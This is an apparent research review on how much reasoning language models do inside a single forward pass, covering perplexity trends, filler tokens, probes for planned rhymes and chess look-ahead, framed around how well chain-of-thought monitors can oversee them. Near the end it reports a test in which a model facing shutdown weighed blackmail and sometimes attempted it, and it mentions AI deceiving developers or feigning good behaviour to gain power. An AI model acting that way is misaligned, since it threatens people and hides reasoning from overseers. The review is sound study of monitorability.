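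*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that a model's log-perplexity on a text is the average, over all tokens, of the penalty that pretraining tries to reduce. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity. For example, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as for guessing coin tosses.

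Lower perplexity may go with better latent reasoning because documents often give the result of a calculation without the working. Under teacher forcing, the model cannot write out the working first, so to predict the result reliably it must either remember it or compute it internally. Pretraining therefore rewards latent reasoning directly, though predicting most words requires very little of it.

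The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026), which reports that lower base-model perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought, as do some changes to the architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that base-model perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished model can do without written reasoning.

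This relation suggests that much of the ability comes from pretraining, though a model may still need later training to use it when someone asks a question.

The perplexity of OpenAI's models has recently fallen much faster than before. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published its perplexity data on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that progress in predicting text is central to understanding AI progress overall. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

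Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Since e^0.156 is about 1.17, the typical probability a new model gives the correct token is now rising by about 17 per cent a year, up from 2 per cent.

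It is unclear how long the faster decline will last. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of research at once. In that case, much of the drop would be a one-off recovery. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. He doubts this, but notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

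Another objection is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the perplexity of 19 open-weight models on code, web pages and other text. The three measures correlated strongly, and which one he used made little difference to his results, although OpenAI's models could behave differently.

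Even if the acceleration is real, no-CoT horizons may not now be growing seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over roughly the same period, no-CoT horizons and two-hop scores rose considerably. Some of the tested models came from other companies, and their perplexity may have fallen more, but later training probably also contributed to these gains.

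Later training certainly improves models in other ways perplexity doesn't capture. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the measure leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Among the models Ivanov studied, a broad index of ability rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, about half as fast as it rose among the best open models overall. But these were reasoning models that could write before answering, so we can't tell from his figures how much latent reasoning improves at a fixed perplexity.

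The broad indices may also miss improvements in latent reasoning. They didn't show the sudden acceleration that appears in OpenAI's perplexity. In a research note of 5 December 2026, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that this could be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If the newest models benefit less from writing more, they could have improved greatly at immediate answers without improving as much on tests that allow long reasoning.

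### GPT-6 Astra and the earlier trend

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better at latent reasoning than its perplexity would suggest. The most specific figures come from Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of draganover's post, so they are less certain than figures directly from a study. OpenAI had fitted its trend line to all its models, including Astra, which made Astra appear to follow the trend. When draganover refitted the line using only earlier models, Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 8 standard deviations above the line on another.

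A standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the line. If earlier models usually fell within about 3 percentage points of it, 6.6 standard deviations would put Astra about 20 points above it. An error in the line would hardly explain a gap this large on two benchmarks, although a line through a small number of models can easily be somewhat wrong.

Astra's architecture probably explains this, since the model reportedly sends its activations through the same layers more than once. By contrast, Allen-Zhu's models with fixed-size memory did worse than their perplexity would suggest. Perplexity may work well for comparing similarly designed models, but a developer who changes the design needs to measure latent reasoning directly.

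According to Barlark, draganover also estimates that an unreleased OpenAI model has a no-CoT horizon of 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) and that horizons will reach an hour in 2027 if the trend continues. The June study's median trend would not reach 25 minutes until 2030. Going from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to 25 requires about three doublings, which would take about three years at the earlier pace.

People outside OpenAI can't test the unreleased model, so the estimate presumably relies on its published perplexity. It depends on extending a trend to a new model, and on human times for tasks of a length that the June study's short-answer questions barely covered. The range of 15 to 50 minutes probably understates the uncertainty. But even the lower figure is five times GPT-5.5's estimated horizon, so it would be a mistake to assume that a limit of about three minutes still applies to the newest models.

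## Checking what extra tokens add

Gemini 3 Pro did better on Greenblatt's two-hop questions when filler tokens followed the question. The filler is the same for every question, so it gives no information about any particular one, and it doesn't add layers to the network. If it still lets a model reason for longer, the number of layers would be a poor guide to what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Pretraining documents, which can run to thousands of tokens, might then help in the same way.

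### More positions, same number of layers

Suppose a network with three layers processes the four tokens "The dog chased its". It computes twelve vectors, three for each token. Layer 1 at "dog" might encode that the subject is an animal, layer 2 at "chased" might combine this with the verb, and layer 3 at "its" might use the result to predict "tail". This path crosses three positions and has three steps, the same number as a path that stays at "its". No path has four steps, because every move to a later position also goes up a layer.

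If we add four dots after "its", the prediction comes from the last dot, and the network computes 24 vectors instead of 12. Information can go from "dog" in layer 1 to the first dot in layer 2 and the last dot in layer 3, which is again three steps. The layer 3 vector at the first dot can't affect the answer, because there is no later layer to use it. With 300 dots, the network would compute 912 vectors, but the longest path would still have three steps. The only extra depth comes from attention, which needs a few more operations to add up more contributions, as the formula for opaque serial depth allows.

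An exchange on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how the dots help the model answer. At each dot's position, the network computes something from the preceding question, and attention at the answer position then reads the results. The dots never change. If the model could choose a different token in place of each dot, that choice could carry a result from layer 3 back to layer 1, and the tokens would form a chain of thought.

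Extra parallel work can replace serial steps when a problem also has a shallower solution. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 48 and 18, Euclid's method divides 48 by 18 (remainder 12), then 18 by 12 (remainder 6), then 12 by 6 (remainder 0), so the answer is 6. Each division needs the remainder from the one before. A network with enough positions could instead test every number from 1 to 18 at the same time and pick the largest that divides both.

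Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved a limit on this kind of substitution in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the shallow-circuit class that is also an upper bound for a single pass without blanks. Padding a text from n tokens to, say, n² makes the equivalent circuit larger but no deeper, so the transformer still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. It can solve every problem in the class because nᵏ blanks are enough to give each choice of k positions in the text its own token, which lets the network check all the choices at once.

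The proof uses an idealised form of attention, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such limits depend little on attention type or network width. *Looped Transformers* (2026) also concludes that padding gives a transformer more working space, but that solving problems outside TC⁰ requires more depth.

### Early tests

The first tests on language models found almost no benefit. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with strings of ellipses, some as long as the longest reasoning it had produced for the question. Real reasoning had improved the model's scores on seven of eight multiple-choice tests, in one case from 28 to 43 per cent. The ellipses raised none of the eight scores and slightly lowered some. Sachan found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5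 or Claude 2, but GPT-4 seemed to improve on one of four mathematical tasks.

These models might have been unable to use filler, or they might never have learned how. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use it. They trained a four-layer network with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For example, 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. A list of twelve numbers contains 220 such triples but only 66 pairs. The network can therefore use each dot to add one pair, check in the next layer whether a third number completes it, and combine the results at the answer position.

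With dots as extra tokens, the network was right every time on lists of twelve. Without them, it reached 66 per cent accuracy, which was close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. On lists of six, it could learn the task with or without the dots.

The network learned to use the dots only from training data in which half the examples contained dots and the other half spelled out all the pairwise sums, a method that can run in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better than without them. In eight of nine runs, adding worked examples in which each step depended on the last didn't help either. Most human reasoning in text is serial in this way, so ordinary pretraining seemed unlikely to teach a model to use filler. Pfau and colleagues expected a model to learn this if natural text contained enough problems that can be solved in parallel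 and enough examples of how to do so.

### Gains in recent models

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that newer models benefit without special training on filler. He tested them on 907 fairly easy competition problems, such as counting the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, and on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Each model saw ten example problems with their answers and then had to answer a new problem immediately. Greenblatt added a row of counting numbers after the problem in some runs and stated the problem several times in others.

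| Model | Competition problems, no additions | With filler | With repeats | Arithmetic, no additions | With filler | With repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

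The filler ran to 300 for the competition problems and 100 for the arithmetic, and the repeated prompts contained five and ten copies of the problem. The gains rose smoothly with the amount of added text, then levelled off or shrank. Claude Opus 3 was the earliest model to show a measurable benefit. But filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53 to 32 per cent, while repeating the problem raised it to 68 per cent.

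Greenblatt estimates that repeats lengthened the no-CoT time horizon on mathematics by a factor of about 1.3 for models that could use them. This increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the horizons.

Repeating a problem doesn't make the network deeper, but unlike filler, it lets the network process the start of the problem using information from the end. In "The dog chased its", the vectors computed at "dog" can't include information from "its", because tokens can't attend to later ones. If the sentence appears twice, the second "dog" can use the whole first copy. Merrill and Sabharwal proved more generally that a left-to-right transformer can reproduce the results of an equally deep one that sees the text in both directions, provided it gets an extra block of tokens for each layer, with each block the same length as the input.

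Greenblatt agrees that filler tokens can't remove the limit set by the number of layers, but argues that they can still help with very serial problems. The two-hop results are an example. A model may fail at a second lookup because it retrieved the first fact too weakly or too late. Extra positions could give it more chances to retrieve that fact in the lower layers, which might let it use more of the depth it already has.

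A larger comparison confirmed that the effect varies between models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 72 to 82 per cent on multiplying two four-digit numbers, while GLM-5 didn't improve significantly. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to rise from 62 to 92 per cent on arithmetic, but it often reasoned in writing despite instructions not to. The researchers had to discard those replies, which may have left the easier problems.

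The same caution applies to GPT-5.5, which scored 98.5 per cent on the multiplications without filler. Still, that score makes it seem even less likely that GPT-4's failure at five-digit multiplication reflects a lasting limit on a single pass.

### Intermediate results above the dots

Higher scores alone can't show what a network computes at the extra positions. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied this in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. For example, they asked the models for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6). They then applied the logit lens at each filler token, converting the vector at every layer into token scores as if it had come from the top layer.

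On questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the first number tended to appear above the first few dots and the second above later ones. The sum appeared in the top layers just before the answer. When the model was wrong, both numbers usually appeared but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add the numbers.

In another task, each value in a chain of equations depended on the one before. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31 to 61 per cent, compared with a gain of three points on sums of two facts. The intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as they did without filler, with earlier values in lower layers and the answer near the top, but they were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. This is what one would expect if filler adds positions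 but not depth, though the comparison covers a single task and Brauer and colleagues present it as a visual summary.

They also tested whether the answer depends on what is stored above the dots. They paired questions that add the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. Then they copied only the stored attention data for the dots from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th place in the second run's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of pairs.

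For sums of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable had 93 per cent of the effect of copying all 53. Copying the other 41 had little effect.

The method needs no training and no answer key, so it could in principle help people monitor hidden reasoning. Another language model, given the 50 highest-scoring tokens from the filler region, identified the intermediate results in 82 to 94 per cent of correctly answered questions. But the researchers chose tasks whose intermediate results are a single number, element or city, and an intention to deceive can't be reduced to one word in this way.

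### Computation or a different reading of the prompt

The extra tokens might only change how the model interprets the prompt. For example, a long row of numbers might suggest that correct answers matter more. When a reader raised this possibility in a comment on Greenblatt's post, Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the competition problems with varied wording.

| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
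| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler promised but not included | 45.8% |
| Filler included and explained | 51.1% |
| Filler included without explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler included but described as a distraction | 51.1% |

The extra tokens therefore matter much more than the prompt's description of them, and their position matters too. Baherwani and colleagues gave the same model multiplication problems with the word "pause" repeated as filler. It scored 80.7 per cent with the filler after the question, 73.4 with the filler before it and 71.8 with none. This supports the idea that the model uses the filler for computation, since any processing at tokens before the question can't use the question. But moving the filler also changes the text immediately before the answer, which might affect the model's behaviour.

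Filler can affect a model's behaviour. A list of animal names used as filler cut the score of another model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 91 per cent to almost zero because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers.

A better control keeps the prompt's words, length and format the same but blocks attention from the filler to the question, so the filler positions can't process it. The gain should then disappear if it comes from extra computation on the question, but remain if it comes from the filler changing how the model interprets the prompt.

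Baherwani and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-235B, using multiplications without worked examples. Adding counting numbers as filler raised the model's score from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent, and it still scored 60.7 per cent when the filler tokens couldn't attend to anything before them. In this case, the gain can't have come from computation on the question at the filler tokens. The filler may have changed how the model distributes its attention.

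That gain was small, however, and the evidence from DeepSeek V3 points the other way. Brauer and colleagues found that its answers depended on what it had stored at the positions of the dots, including calculated values that it could not have copied from the question. Even this doesn't prove that filler adds computation. Sachan warned that in tests of this kind, a model could copy the relevant details of a question to the filler positions and solve it there, which might move the work without adding to it. Each explanation is probably right for some models and tasks. A much stronger test would be to stop the filler tokens in DeepSeek V3 from attending to the question, using the equations where filler nearly doubled the score rather than a task where it added only three or four points.

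### Text the model did not write

In pretraining, the document itself supplies extra positions, so the model doesn't need filler. In a document of 1,000 tokens, the last prediction can draw on what the network computed at all the earlier positions. Weight updates that improve one prediction also change the computation at the earlier positions that fed into it, so models learn, as Sachan notes, to compute things in advance that will help with later tokens. Planning could benefit too if the relevant facts come early in a long document, because the network can process them in parallel well before it uses the result.

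Filler tokens seem to help little on ordinary text. *Attempting base model inference scaling with filler tokens* (2026) describes an attempt to improve four base models by doubling every token, so that "The quick brown" became "The The quick quick brown brown". After fine-tuning on text similar to pretraining data, the models predicted the real tokens hardly any better than before, with at most a marginal gain for a DeepSeek model. The fine-tuning was light and may not have taught the models to use the extra tokens. Brauer and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks pretrained with special pause tokens improved on several benchmarks, whereas adding the tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

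Reasoning written by other people helps a network more than blank positions do, because it supplies finished steps. Suppose a textbook solves a problem in twenty lines, each depending on the one before. When the network predicts the twentieth line, it receives the results of the other nineteen as input at its lowest layer. It has to add only one step, although the whole argument may be far too long for a single pass. The same applies to an essay that works out, step by step, how an AI could behave well in training to gain power later. A network predicting the essay's next sentence can start from the conclusions already in the text.

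The argument from the missing notes is therefore right that a model in pretraining reads none of its own reasoning, but the model may still have other written reasoning to build on. The document's author chooses every step, though, so nothing the network works out in its upper layers can change the text. Written steps also remove the need for the network to learn to do them without writing them out, much as the correct route did in Bachmann and Nagarajan's map task. For a plan that no document spells out, the network would have many positions but only the depth of one pass.

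## Looking for plans inside the network

Test scores show how much a model can work out in one forward pass, but not whether it is planning. For example, a model can do both lookups in a two-hop question without representing anything about its later output. To find plans, researchers search the activations for information about tokens the model has yet to output.

In this research, a network plans if it represents a future outcome and that representation affects what it outputs now. For example, a model asked which animal has a trunk might answer "An elephant". It writes "an" before "elephant", so to get the article right reliably, it must take the noun into account before writing it. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses "forward planning" for forming a representation of the later word, and "backward planning" for using that representation to choose the words that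 lead there.

This definition requires much less than planning in the everyday sense. A model can meet it without comparing alternatives or working through several steps, so a model that meets it may still be far from being able to plot against its developers.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers usually begin with a probe, a small model they train to predict something specific from another network's activations. To test whether a model chooses a rhyme in advance, they might record its activation vector at the end of the first line for a thousand couplets, along with the rhyme word the model later wrote. The probe learns to predict the word from the vector. If it also does well on new couplets, the vector contains information about the rhyme.

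A probe can mislead in two ways. If it is too flexible, it may learn to solve the problem itself, so researchers compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on an untrained network or on other positions. The probe may also detect information that the network doesn't use, in which case changing that information wouldn't change the network's output.

Researchers therefore also change the activations and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy a vector from one run into the same place in the other. In steering, they add a vector that shifts the activations in a chosen direction, often the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. If the change makes a couplet rhyme with "king" instead of "fright", the model was using the activations they changed. The experiments on two-hop questions and filler tokens combined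 the same two kinds of evidence.

### A rhyme word before the line begins

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out whether the model chose its rhyme in advance or only when it reached the last word, they trained a second network to break Haiku's activations into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to a recognisable concept.

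Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The planned word also affected the rest of the line, because the "rabbit" feature promoted the comparison that begins with "like".

The researchers also added features for words that didn't rhyme. After a first line about moonlight, Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they added a feature for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, this worked only at the line break.

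The 70 per cent figure measures how reliably the model writes towards a word that someone else has put there, not how often it chooses a word in advance by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly. It also changed the words before the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words like "night".

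In another test, they left the activations unchanged. They took a second line that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed its last word along with the whole first line. They asked the model to complete the rest. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have made that rhyme more likely.

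Maar and colleagues also tested base versions of nearly all the models. The base versions rhymed less consistently than the finished ones but still showed planning. Models therefore seem to learn this much planning from pretraining, without first learning to reason from their own text.

### Stored plans and repeated work

It is less clear whether these models, like Haiku, store a plan at the line break. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme, and the model can attend to that word at any later token. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested both positions in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, their probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, on average eight tokens before the rhyme word. They then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme.

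| Model | Can a probe read the rhyme at the line break? | Does replacing the vector there change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | Yes, up to 63% of the time |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | Almost never |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | Almost never |

In Qwen3 and Llama, replacing the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, whichever layer Ma and Rui chose. In Gemma, this worked only up to about layer 30. In later layers, the vector at the line break had to be replaced instead. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Changing only what those heads carried between the two positions produced the other rhyme 57 per cent of the time, nearly as often as replacing the whole vector.

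The Gemma figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48 to 78 per cent. But the contrast with the other two models is large, and probes alone would not have revealed it, because they would suggest that all three models have a plan at the line break.

The models that don't use the line break can still write towards a rhyme. Each time they choose a word, they can attend to the end of the first line and work out again which sounds would fit. This weakens the premise that no plan survives from one pass to the next unless the model writes it down. If the text still contains what led to the plan, a later pass may be able to form it again.

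### Preparation and by-products

Even when activations help predict later tokens, the network may not have computed them for that purpose. In "The dog chased its", recognising an animal at "dog" helps predict "chased" and later helps predict "tail". Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such useful by-products breadcrumbs and contrast them with pre-caching, in which the network computes something that doesn't help with the current prediction but will help with a later one.

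Wu and colleagues tested for pre-caching with "myopic" training, in which the loss on a later token does not adjust the computation at earlier tokens. A myopic network can still read its earlier activations, but training never rewards it for making them useful for later predictions.

The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. The network receives a series of numbers and must sometimes add up the sines of the previous ten. With ordinary training, a two-layer network learned to compute each sine as soon as the number arrived, even though it might never need the result. Myopic networks did little better than one that always answers zero.

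Wu and colleagues then trained small networks with the GPT-2 architecture on ordinary text. The penalty in this table is log-perplexity, so lower is better.

| Network | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic network's typical probability for the correct token was only about 11 per cent lower than the ordinary network's. It also kept about 94 per cent of the benefit the ordinary network got from earlier positions. At this size, then, nearly all the useful information in earlier activations consists of breadcrumbs.

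These networks had only 124 million parameters and processed passages of 64 tokens, which leaves little room for long preparation. When Wu and colleagues gave existing models further training of both kinds, the gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, so they may prepare much more.

A later test on a larger model still supports the breadcrumbs explanation. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines which features of Gemma 2 help a simple probe predict tokens up to five places ahead. Features that help with the current prediction contributed more than features the model had prepared for later. This is a correlation across features, and the study did not change the activations to check it.

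Networks may plan little on ordinary text because planning seldom helps predict it. In general text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies, but they did far better at that distance in couplets. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), small networks trained on sentences from an artificial grammar had information mainly about the next few tokens, while those trained to find paths also had a good deal about later ones. Finding little sign of planning on average text therefore does not rule out planning on text where it helps.

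### Several moves ahead in chess

Chess gives researchers a better chance of finding a multi-step plan, because they can calculate the best sequence of moves and know which squares it involves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the 15-layer transformer inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The program normally uses this network to guide a search through possible continuations, but the researchers removed the search. The network alone chooses a move in one forward pass and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

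In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't, so the solutions probably needed some calculation.

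The network treats each square of the board like a token in a text. Given the square where the first move lands, a probe predicted where the third would land with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on an untrained copy.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed one detail of the board, such as adding a piece, and copied vectors from the altered position into the original run. At layer 10, replacing the vector for the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) reduced the chance of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most sensitive other square produced the equivalent of a drop from 50 to only about 37 per cent.

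They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In the example, it carries information from h4 to g6, where the network needs it to choose the knight move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent.

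Other heads attend along the paths a particular kind of piece can take. In puzzles whose solution continued beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from carrying information out of the square where that move landed. The effect was just as large in 60 per cent of the puzzles, which suggests that the network also computes what the third move would lead to.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the network can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead. If Cruz counts moves the same way, that is four moves by one player and three by the other. The network also considers more than one line of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

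However, a plan in the activations may not determine the final move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which preferences learned in training override the network's look-ahead.

### From chess to language

The chess results are weak evidence about what language models learn. Leela's network trained on the results of searches by an earlier version, so it could predict its training data better by reproducing what a search would find. A language model trains on text, and predicting most next words requires no such calculation. Leela also only plays chess, which has fixed rules, while a language model's layers have to handle every subject in its training data. Leela's input contains the whole position, and every square can attend to every other, whereas a language model's tokens can attend only to earlier ones. Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions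 about language models.

Leela's network has 15 layers and no way to write down intermediate steps, yet its choice of move depends on later moves that neither player has made. This contradicts any general claim that one forward pass is too short for planning. A language model with several times as many layers has enough layers for this kind of planning, although it may never have learned to do it.

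### A short horizon in written reasoning

If language models did form long plans silently, those plans might be found at the start of a chain of thought. Xu, Yu and colleagues looked for them in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (February 2026), using 12 datasets that ranged from commonsense questions to mathematics and logic puzzles. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks so that it would reason more directly. At each token of the written reasoning, they tested whether probes could predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer.

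In one task, the models had to say whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The whole list was in the prompt, so a model that had worked everything out in advance would have had the answer from the start. Both models wrote out a count, and the probe's score stayed at chance until they had counted the last digit.

| Point in the written count | Model trained on the tasks | Qwen3-32B |
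|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 51% | 52% |
| After the second-last digit | 51% | 51% |
| After the last digit | 97% | 94% |

In a puzzle about whether two points lie on the same loop, the probes could similarly detect the answer only once the model had traced a complete path or loop. They could reliably predict the length of the reasoning only in tasks where that length depends on the length of the input, which is available to the model without planning.

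On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, the answer was often partly readable within the first few tokens, but these early readings were usually less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond at once. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer rather than a worked-out plan, and that the models mostly prepare their next step.

This is good evidence about how these two models reason when they can write, but weaker evidence about what they could do without writing, because a model that is about to count digits on the page doesn't need to count them in advance. Xu and colleagues also only probed the activations and never changed them. Their probes were trained to predict answers and lengths, not intentions or strategies, and could have missed a plan in a form they weren't trained to read. Still, Qwen3-32B also did little better than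 chance on the digit and loop tasks when it had to answer immediately, so there was probably no hidden solution to find in those cases.

### How much a model can hold at once

A model also has to store the parts of a plan somewhere. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) takes its name from a neuroscience theory that the brain has a small shared workspace whose contents many specialised processes can use. To look for something similar in Claude models, the researchers found, for each token in the vocabulary, a direction in the activations that on average makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. The strongest directions at any point give a short list of words that the model may be using but has not written.

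The method also found planned rhymes. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" on its list and then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme also determined the word before it.

The method can follow several steps of a calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 immediately. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the list about 71 per cent of the way up the layers, and 42 followed about eight percentage points higher. The answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Patching confirmed that the model used these results at those depths.

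The workspace is small. About 25 directions are typically active at a time, but several of them may represent a single idea. When a model read a list of unrelated words, the workspace held only about six of them at any one position across all the layers where it operates, and one or two in a single layer. The model could hold two concepts at once, but it had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic while holding an unrelated concept.

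These figures measure how many things a model holds at once, not how many steps it can take. In the calculation, each result replaced the one before it at the top of the list, so a chain of this kind needs little space. A plan in which one move depends on several earlier results would need more space. The true capacity may be larger than these figures, because the method mainly finds concepts that a single token can express, and more than 90 per cent of the variation in the activations lies outside the workspace.

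In an experiment that comes closer to scheming, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job in which it discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, its list included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the words related to tests and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13 of another 180 runs. Its unstated recognition of the test therefore affected its behavior. But the model wrote out its reasoning before it acted, so the experiment doesn't show that it formed a plan for blackmail in a single pass.

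### The longest plan so far

The longest plan in these studies is the chess network's look-ahead of up to seven moves. The causal evidence is most detailed for the third move, where Jenner and colleagues could trace the information back to the choice of the first move. In language models, the longest plan is for a rhyme word about eight tokens ahead. The rhyme word affects the words that lead up to it, but it is a single target that the model can reach without working out a series of actions. Opus 4.5's arithmetic takes more dependent steps, but it isn't a plan because the intermediate results don't represent anything the model will do later.

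None of these studies found a language model holding a sequence of future actions in its activations, but they hardly looked for one, because they tested for rhymes, answers and upcoming tokens. In chess, researchers can use the best line of play to choose which squares to examine. To look for a plan to deceive a developer, they would first have to guess what its steps might be and how the network represents them.

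## Allowing for networks that reuse their layers

So far, the length of a forward pass has depended on how many layers the network has. A looped transformer breaks this link by sending its activations through the same layers several times before it outputs a token, a technique also known as recurrent depth. Other designs loosen the limit much further by carrying hidden information from one token to the next. The subject became urgent in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI had used loops in GPT-6 Astra.

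### Running the same layers twice

Suppose a three-layer network processes "The dog chased its" and runs its layers twice. After the first round, the output of layer 3 goes back into layer 1, so layer 1 gets the whole vector instead of just a token. The computation is six layers deep, but the network stores the weights of only three. In general, running k layers r times gives k × r layers of computation with the weights of k.

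Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model with publicly available weights, works this way. It runs its 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44. As Raschka explains, the second round needs no extra memory for weights but nearly doubles the computation. Nanbeige's developers found that two rounds gave the best trade-off, since a third made training much slower for little gain.

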